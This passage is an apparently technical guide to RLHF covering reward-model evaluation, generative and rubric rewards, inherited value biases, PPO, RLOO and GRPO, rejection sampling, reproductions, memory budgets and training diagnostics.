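To test whether its reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labellers in the training groups and slightly fewer, 69.6 per cent, by labellers in the held-out group. The first figure almost equals the 72.6 per cent rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. Accuracy of 95 per cent on ordinary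 human preferences therefore suggests that test pairs have leaked into the training data or that the pairs are very easy.

### RewardBench 2

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well a reward model has learned one dataset. Researchers use shared benchmarks to compare reward models from different groups. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), consists of pairs with a right and a wrong answer. Many of its prompts come from tests that developers also run on finished assistants.

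Malik and colleagues took about 70 per cent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and succeeds only if it gives the one correct answer the highest score. The table includes results for a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the answers in writing.

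| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, according to two AI judges | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Correct result, checked by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a written standard requires | 96.7 | 88.1 |
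| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties domain instead uses prompts with several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer, without large gaps among the seven. A large gap would train the policy to always name the same color.

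Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, which requires the model to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that does this 90 per cent of the time with any single wrong answer will do it only 73 per cent of the time with all three, if its errors are independent.

The safety scores also reflect a policy that not everyone will share. One example counts refusal as the correct response to a request for instructions to build a tattoo gun at home. A team that would rather have its assistant explain the risks and help should not aim for a high score in this domain.

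### Does accuracy predict a better assistant?

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without changing any weights. They had the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' average results across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark predicts best-of-N performance well.

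They also trained the same Tülu model against 17 of the reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last two columns below come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
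|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, prompts similar to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tülu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu model, labels reversed on purpose | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. This is odd because Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model and a tokenizer, and differ only in their post-training. Among the nine well-matched reward models, one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark led to almost the same result as one that scored 68.7.

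Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they found that reward models score text from their own line of models slightly higher than other reward models do, which may be part of it. The gap persisted when they changed the KL penalty, but they tested only three reward models and one policy, and their nine tests mostly measure skills rather than whether people like the answers. Chang and colleagues at Amazon also took their rewards from another group's published model and still saw large gains on open-ended requests. A mismatch is therefore a reason to run a trial before a long training run, but it doesn't rule a reward model out.

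Earlier work had raised doubts about judging reward models by accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the true human preference. They measured how much of the possible improvement a policy lost by training on one of the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models with several published reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the resulting models. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse assistants.

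The most recent test is even less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 published reward models. A separate reward model served as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

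These results are more consistent than they first appear. Reversing labels creates some very bad reward models, which are easy to distinguish from good ones by their accuracy. Published reward models are all reasonably good, and a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy between them predicts little.

Shang and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. In reinforcement learning, an answer generally becomes more probable if its score is above the policy's current average, and less probable if below. Suppose the average is 0.5, and the reward model scores two poor answers 0.1 and 0.2, with the worse answer getting the higher score. This counts as an error in an accuracy test, but training still makes both answers less probable.

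Some reward model errors even help training. In a small simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre answer started out much more probable than the best one, training on the true rewards made the policy settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 let the policy learn the best one without getting stuck. The proof covers a much simpler kind of policy than a language model, so it is better evidence that such errors exist than of how often they occur.

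Based on this, the researchers built a less strict measure. It counts a ranking as wrong only if a rejected answer scores above both the preferred answer and the policy's average score on that prompt. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement also stayed below 0.4.

The easiest useful check is to label a few hundred pairs of the policy's own answers to the prompts that reinforcement learning will use, then measure the reward model's accuracy on them. Wen and colleagues found that, for PPO, accuracy predicted the policy's performance steadily less well as the test prompts moved away from the ones used to judge the policy. Where the answers came from mattered less in their experiments. A second check is to sample 16 answers to each of 50 prompts and read the highest-scoring ones, which can reveal whether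 the reward model favors padding or flattery before the policy learns to produce them. If two reward models pass both checks, only a short training run with each can show which is better.

### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model gives reasons for its judgment, unlike a reward model that outputs only a score. It reads the prompt and two answers, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict of A or B. Trainers can teach it with reinforcement learning, using the human label as the correct answer.

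In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how writing a reflection changes a reward model's accuracy. Their model, built on Qwen3-14B, gives a one-token verdict, writes a short reflection, then gives a second verdict. To stop it from simply repeating the first verdict, they trained it on each pair of responses twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, and rewarded only the final verdict. The table gives accuracy on the first RewardBench, on RM-Bench, where subtle errors and differences in style make the choice harder, and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

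| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| Reflection only when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| Reflection every time | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| Best single-score model in the comparison (70B) | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |

The writing helped most on the harder sets. Much of it was unnecessary, though, because the probabilities behind the first verdict already show how sure the model is:

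confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

In the second row, the model writes a reflection only if this value is below 5, meaning the odds for its first choice are less than about 148 to 1. This kept most of the gain and skipped the reflection on clear cases.

The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives single scores, so it is too early to conclude that written judgements are better. On RewardBench 2, the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 7.6 points more than INF-ORM, the 70B model in the last row. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every domain except maths, where working through the problem is an obvious advantage.

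The other difficulty is the number of tokens these comparisons require. One model that Zhu and colleagues tested generated about 1,000 tokens per comparison. If the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements and about 28,000 tokens, while a single-score model reads each answer once and generates no text. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer requires only eight judgements.

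The written reasons can also be flawed even when the verdict is correct. A verdict has only two possible values, so a model can be right by luck or for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with critiques people had written for the same pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. For strong models, roughly 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. In one example, a model picked the better account of the French Revolution because of its structure and called both accounts factually correct, although the one it rejected contained errors.

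The researchers then added a bonus for critiques that matched the human one, which also made the verdicts more accurate. Their measure can mark down a sound critique because it differs from the human one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the written judgement explains the score.

### Rubric scores

Rubric rewards, for which an AI judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, often take the form of a weighted average:

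r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ cₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here cₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. If a prompt asks for a three-paragraph apology to a customer, the rubric might give 3 points for naming the mistake, 2 for offering a remedy and 1 for having three paragraphs. A three-paragraph answer that names the mistake but offers no remedy scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Scoring against a list of criteria gives each answer its own score with a known zero, which a comparison does not. A team can compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings one criterion at a time, and can change a criterion without collecting new preference pairs. The obvious weakness is that qualities not on the list don't affect the score. Someone also has to write criteria for every kind of prompt, or have a model write them.

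Partial credit can also cause problems. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule obeyed, and the other gave a full point only for obeying both. When the model already obeyed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two rules started out about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

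This seems to contradict Clay and colleagues, who recommend partial credit for behaviour that a model rarely produces. The difference is how rare full success is. If the policy never obeys both rules in the sampled answers, an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues also saw cases where only partial credit worked. It makes sense to measure how often the starting policy meets each criterion, and all of them together, before choosing the weights.

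### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may keep preferences that nobody expressed in the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading open-weight reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma 2. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score many possible one-word answers.

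The researchers sorted the answers with a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency, such as success and skill, and for communion, such as love and friendship. Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 wordings about the worst thing ever. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

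The same split appeared in the word probabilities of smaller Llama and Gemma models, both the assistants and the base models, so it probably comes from pretraining.

More preference data largely removed the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, with identical settings and data within each pair. They used 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another collection, Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it closed. The amount of data affected the gap, but its source made little difference.

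That figure isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and training it on more than 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text. The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Training every weight might erase a different amount of the inheritance.

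It is unclear how much these leanings matter in practice, because the experiments scored only single-word answers to questions users rarely ask, and the researchers trained no assistants on these reward models. But a small, consistent lean in the reward can add up over many thousands of updates, particularly on questions about careers, family or politics, where the labels give little guidance. Few teams could afford to remove the lean with more data, since 100,000 new pairs at $5 to $17 each would cost $500,000 to $1.7 million. A cheaper precaution is to run the one-word prompts on each candidate before choosing one.

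### Using a published reward model or training one

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score of any model that Malik and colleagues list, above several with 70 billion weights, and it is small enough to run on modest hardware. It is a sensible choice for picking the best of several finished answers, filtering samples before supervised fine-tuning, or labelling pairs when there is no money to pay people, because benchmark scores predict success well in these uses. Newer reward models may have overtaken it, so it is worth checking the current rankings first.

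The case is weaker for reinforcement learning. A published reward model is already trained and makes a good baseline, and Amazon's results show that it can be enough. Training a new one makes more sense if the policy comes from a different model family than the published reward model, if its users ask for things that are rare in public data, or if the team has its own rules on matters like refusals. Malik and colleagues advise copying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe rather than using its weights. To do this, a team would start from its own SFT model and train on large public preference datasets and new comparisons of that model's answers.

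The resulting reward model will probably score lower on RewardBench 2 than Skywork's. That alone is no reason to discard it, because the benchmark predicted little among well-matched models. However, if the policy, the reference model and the reward model all come from the same base model, they are likely to share its biases, which a benchmark won't reveal and the KL penalty won't correct.

With both kinds available, a team can train the policy briefly against each and have people compare the results without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a clear winner. The winning reward model will eventually become unsuitable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that learned reward models need updates as the policy improves, because the policy begins to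 write answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train them.

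## Optimizing the model against the reward

Once a team has chosen a reward model, it can use that model's scores to update the policy's weights. The main decision is how much to let the policy differ from the starting model.

### The objective

Training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

E is an average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy generates for them. The reward model's score is r(x, y). The policy gives the whole answer a probability of π(y | x), and the frozen reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The trainer chooses the coefficient β, which sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each unit of divergence.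 Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives its usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

For a single answer, the program subtracts β times the log-probability ratio from the score. Suppose β is 0.05. One answer scores 2.0 and has a log ratio of 10, and another scores 2.4 with a log ratio of 25:

2.0 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.50
2.4 − 0.05 × 25 = 1.15

The second answer has the higher score but the lower net reward. A log ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write exactly this text. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the change per token is small, with each token becoming on average about 5 per cent more probable. A log ratio of 25 means about 13 per cent per token.

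The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that under π* every answer to a prompt has the same net reward, β log Z(x). If the two answers above belong to one prompt, the gap between 1.50 and 1.15 means that the policy has not reached the optimum and that more training should favour the first answer. A β of 0.05 constrains the policy only weakly, since a difference of 0.4 in score multiplies the odds between two answers by e⁸, about 3,000. Real runs usually stop well short of that, so the stopping point can matter as much as β.

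The KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy writes text that the reference model would almost never produce, but small when the policy only stops writing some of the reference model's good answers. The penalty is therefore better at preventing strange text than at preserving variety.

Early programs adjusted β during training. OpenAI's 2019 code, which Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs, started β at 0.15 and raised or lowered it to keep the KL near 6. Most current programs keep β fixed, according to Lambert, and many teams that train on verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty. RLHF runs have more reason to keep the penalty because a learned reward model is generally easier to exploit than a unit test.

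### One training step

A run repeats the same five operations, often thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, typically 256 to 1,024, and let the policy write one or more answers to each. Store the answers and the probability of every token.
2. Score each finished answer with the reward model, and run the reference model over the same tokens to get its probabilities.
3. Compute each answer's advantage A, which is how much better its reward is than the reward to expect on that prompt.
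4. Update the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.
5. Send the new weights to the program that generates answers, and start again with new prompts.

The update in the fourth operation follows the gradient A × ∇ log π(y | x), averaged over the batch. If the program used raw rewards in place of advantages, two answers with rewards of 5 and 6 would both become more probable, and the policy would learn only from the small difference between two large pushes. Subtracting the expected reward, which trainers call a baseline, removes most of that noise. It does not bias the result as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer, since a constant push on every answer averages to nothing:

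Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The algorithms below differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline and how they limit the size of each update.

### PPO: clipped updates and a value network

Writing answers is slow, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks a ratio for each token, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it:

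ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

π_old is the policy from the start of the current batch, a much more recent model than π_ref. For each token, PPO then maximizes

min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where clip forces the ratio into the given range and ε is usually 0.1 or 0.2. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Updates can raise its probability to 0.12, where the objective becomes flat and the token gets no further push from this batch. If updates for other tokens have lowered it to 0.07, the objective still slopes and pulls it back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the flat part begins below 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go further but sets no hard limit, because updates for other tokens can still carry the probability past 0.12.

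With a single update per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. Lambert notes that many language model runs make only one update per batch, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. The Tülu 3 team made four passes over each batch for its 8B and 70B models, but kept training stable for the 405B model by making only one.

PPO's second component is the value network, a language model with one numerical output at every position. It predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO charges each token its own share of the KL penalty and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If rₜ is the reward at token t and Vₜ is the prediction just before that token, the prediction error is

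δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

with V set to zero after the end of the answer. The advantage adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose an answer has three tokens, the predictions before them are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6, the final score is 1.5, and the KL penalty is zero.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error δ | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
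| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With λ at 0, the drop in predicted reward counts against the second token. With λ at 1, each token's advantage is the final score minus the reward predicted before that token. The usual setting of 0.95 relies mostly on the final score and makes limited use of the predictions.

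When the value network's predictions are good, PPO can identify the sentence that spoiled an answer. However, this requires training a second network, often as large as the policy, and its predictions can make early updates erratic. OpenAI and the Tülu 3 team initialized the value network with the reward model's weights so that its first predictions were already in the right range. Another remedy is to train the value network alone for a while before changing the policy.

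### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Sampling several answers to the same prompt and averaging their rewards gives an estimate of the expected reward with less compute. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, multiplies the gradient by the reward minus a baseline. In its leave-one-out version (RLOO), the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to that prompt. Because an answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline, the gradient stays unbiased.

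GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on maths, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are both methods for four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6:

| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other three | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| RLOO advantage | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Reward minus the group average of 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
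| GRPO advantage, after dividing by 1.87 | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |

The RLOO advantages are 4/3 times −2, −1, 0 and 3. That factor is the same for every prompt, so a small change in the learning rate would cancel it. The standard deviation, √3.5 ≈ 1.87 here, varies between prompts, so dividing by it changes how much weight each prompt gets.

Rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 produce the same GRPO advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the best answer to the worst 51 per cent of the time in the first case, where the rewards differ by 0.05, and 99 per cent of the time in the second, where they differ by 5. GRPO makes equally large updates in both cases, so noise in a learned reward model's scores can cause large updates.

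With right-or-wrong rewards, by contrast, a single correct answer out of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer gets 1 when half are correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes not dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives more weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Lambert points out that a hard problem with a single correct answer may be the one most worth learning from. This argument for dividing is weaker in RLHF, where a small spread in rewards often means that the answers are about equally good.

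GRPO uses PPO's clipped ratio but gives every token of an answer the same advantage. It usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, while PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward. Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, which can encourage padding because a longer bad answer is penalized less per token. With an advantage of −2, each token has a weight of −0.02 in a 100-token answer and −0.002 in a 1,000-token answer. Dividing by a fixed number for all answers, or by the total number of tokens in the batch, avoids this.

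The ratios can become unstable in mixture-of-experts models such as Trinity Large, where a small change in weights may send a token through different parts of the network. Two newer methods address this. GSPO computes one average ratio for the whole answer. CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight, so that no token loses its gradient.

For a first RLHF run, RLOO or GRPO without the division looks sensible, because both remove the value network and its problems. There is little evidence for choosing any one algorithm over the others. OpenRLHF's developers cite results in which REINFORCE++, another variant without a value network, was more stable than GRPO and faster than PPO, but they also proposed REINFORCE++.

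### Best-of-N and training on the best samples

Two simpler methods use the same scores with no reinforcement learning algorithm. One is best-of-N sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The KL between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary answers is at most

log N − (N − 1) / N

which is 1.84 for 16 answers and 3.17 for 64. Best-of-N therefore stays close to the starting model, and it is a useful baseline for any reinforcement learning run. Its drawback is cost, because every reply to a user takes N times as much generation.

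In rejection sampling, the model generates many answers to each prompt during training, the reward model picks the best, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on those with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert reports that successful recipes sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so lower temperatures make the samples more alike.

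One can select either the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. Selecting within each prompt is safer because scores are not comparable across prompts. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers each, taking the top five scores overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another.

Rejection sampling doesn't use bad answers for training. If four answers to a prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, it fine-tunes the model only on the last, while RLOO also makes the first two less probable. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and nobody has published standard settings for its fine-tuning step. As an easy control, he suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers. If it does as well as the first, selecting answers with the reward model added nothing.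 A team that already has working SFT code can run this test in a few days, before it builds anything more complicated.

### What the open reproductions found

Papers on RLHF leave out many small decisions, and outsiders had trouble repeating OpenAI's results. Hugging Face rebuilt the 2019 code, which trained GPT-2 models to continue text in a given style, and closely matched its learning curves. One obstacle was a difference between versions of the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. PyTorch, now the standard library, in effect multiplies this constant by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) at update t. This factor is about 0.03 for the first update, so early steps can be much larger than in OpenAI's TensorFlow version.

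With the same answers and rewards, PyTorch's version produced a KL about six times as large early in training, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many tokens. The smallest GPT-2 performed about the same with either version. The larger GPT-2 XL had spikes in KL, reaching 17.5 in one run.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They ran everything with four random seeds and used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for SFT, the reward model and PPO. Their reproduction ran on PyTorch, so PyTorch's version of Adam does not prevent a good result.

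In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat the posters' own nearly 80 per cent of the time, and larger models did better. Part of the PPO models' advantage over the SFT models came from writing longer summaries, since the win rate rose with length. At equal length, the PPO models still won more often.

The two reproductions list dozens of details between them but tested only a few separately.

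| Detail | Reason for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match the optimizer's small constant | Prevents oversized early updates | Direct comparison; larger effect on the larger model |
| Divide token scores by the sampling temperature before computing probabilities | The program then uses the probabilities it really sampled from | Informal test; without it, KL rose faster and results got worse |
| Rescale rewards in each batch to a variance of 1 | Evens out the size of updates | Direct comparison; shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but about the same quality at equal length |
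| Turn off dropout, which disables random parts of the network | Probabilities would otherwise change between two readings of the same text | Recommended, with no separate test |
| Start the value network from the reward model | Better early predictions | Recommended, with no separate test |
| Give unfinished answers a fixed score of −1 | The reward model has learned to score only complete answers | Recommended, with no separate test |

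If the fixed score for unfinished answers is too high, it can favor them over finished ones. One of Huang and colleagues' reward models gave a finished summary from an SFT model a score of −3.4, so an unfinished one would have received a higher score. A trainer should check the scores of ordinary answers first and set the fixed score below nearly all of them.

Two of the 1B runs failed. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy had started to run words together without spaces. Yet these runs had higher net rewards than the others, even though the penalty at β = 0.05 subtracts 4.25 points for a KL of 85. PPO was optimizing the reward as intended, and the fault probably lay with the reward model. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of test pairs, worse than chance, while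 the 6.9B ones agreed on 77 per cent.

### Memory for an 8B model

PPO keeps four networks in memory. At two bytes per weight, an 8B model takes 16 GB, so four of that size take 64 GB before training starts. For each weight being trained, Adam training adds a gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes), bringing the total to 16 bytes.

Low-rank adapters sharply reduce the memory needed for training because only the small added matrices need gradients and Adam's running averages. Rank-16 adapters on every weight matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B have about 42 million weights, which take about 0.7 GB including gradients and optimizer state. Adapters also let two networks share one copy of the frozen weights. The reference model is the policy with its adapters switched off, and a value network initialized from the reward model can use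 the reward model's frozen weights with its own adapters.

| Estimated memory (GB) | Full training | Adapters, separate copies | Adapters, shared copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 128 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Value network | 128 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Reference model | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Reward model | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total for PPO | 288 | 65 | 33 |
| Total for RLOO or GRPO | 160 | 49 | 33 |

These totals exclude the memory needed for generation and for the network's intermediate results during training. The program that generates answers usually keeps its own copy of the policy, which takes another 16 GB. It also stores about 0.13 MB for each token of text in progress, so generating 100 answers of 2,000 tokens at once takes about 26 GB. Full PPO on an 8B model therefore needs about eight 80 GB GPUs. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100s, and for the 6.9B model they still moved the reference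 and reward models to the computer's main memory. With shared adapters, a single 80 GB GPU may be enough if the batches are small. Adapters limit how training can change the policy, so a team with the hardware for both methods would benefit from comparing adapters with full training in a short run.

### Open software

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2026) compares 14 open training libraries, including TRL, verl, OpenRLHF, NVIDIA's NeMo RL, slime and SkyRL. Most can spread updates over many GPUs, handle answers from slightly outdated policies and resume after a crash. According to the comparison, none of the 14 has a way to calibrate a learned reward model or track its uncertainty, so a developer who relies on a library's defaults will get no warning when the reward model starts to fail.

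OpenRLHF has a typical design in which vLLM generates the answers, DeepSpeed updates the weights, and Ray coordinates them. Generation takes 80 per cent of the time in RLHF, according to OpenRLHF. The library supports PPO, RLOO, GRPO and several variants, and it can train either adapters or the full model. Its example for an 8B model samples 1,024 answers and updates on 128 at a time. Each batch therefore gets eight updates, so clipping matters even though each answer is used only once.

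Using separate programs creates a subtle error. The generator and the trainer round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by

min( π_trainer / π_generator, C )

where the cap C is often 2. Some bias can remain, because the proof that a constant push averages to nothing holds only if the answers come from exactly the model being trained. A newer method, score centring, estimates the leftover push and subtracts it. Lambert says that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it. The problem is worst in large mixture-of-experts models that reason at length, and a small model with short answers may not need the second correction.

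### What to log

A run can finish without an error message and still produce a worse model. A team can catch most failures by tracking five measures: the reward model's score, the KL, answer length, entropy, and quality on held-out prompts. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, averaged over positions. It is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. To measure held-out quality, a team can have people or an AI judge unrelated to the reward model compare the current model's answers with the SFT model's on a few hundred unseen prompts.

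| Measure | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises fast, then slowly | Normal |
| Reward | Flat from the start | Learning rate too low, answers that all score alike, or a bug |
| Reward | Rises while held-out quality falls | Over-optimization; go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| KL | Climbs gradually | Normal |
| KL | Jumps within a few updates | Updates too large or β too small |
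| KL | Clearly above zero before the first update, or negative on average | The program is computing the two models' probabilities differently |
| Length | Rises with the reward | Possible padding; compare quality at equal length |
| Length | Many answers reach the limit | The reward model is scoring unfinished text |
| Entropy | Falls towards zero early | Answers are becoming alike, so comparisons teach little |
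| Entropy | Keeps climbing | Text may be turning random; read some samples |
| Held-out quality | Rises, then levels off | A good point to stop |
| Held-out quality | Knowledge tests drop 10 to 20 points | A broken set-up, not just weak data |

PPO and GRPO runs should also log the share of tokens that clipping affects. Lambert takes a share of zero as a sign that clipping never acts, and a share above half as a sign that the policy is changing too fast. If the share stays at exactly zero even when a batch gets several updates, the program may be comparing the stored probabilities with themselves. Other silent bugs he lists are training on the user's tokens or on padding, and attaching the reward to the last position in the sequence when the answer ended earlier. When the measures are just noisy, a larger batch often helps more than changing other settings, because reinforcement learning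 gradients are far noisier than supervised ones.

A quick way to tell whether a bug or a bad reward is causing a problem is to replace the reward model for an hour with a trivial reward, such as minus the number of words. A working program should make the answers visibly shorter within a few dozen updates. If it doesn't, the fault is in the training code or its settings.

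## Training on preference pairs without a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward model and a program that keeps generating answers while the policy trains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy directly on preference pairs without either. The DPO loss is almost the same as the loss used to train a reward model.

### Deriving the loss

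The derivation starts from the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

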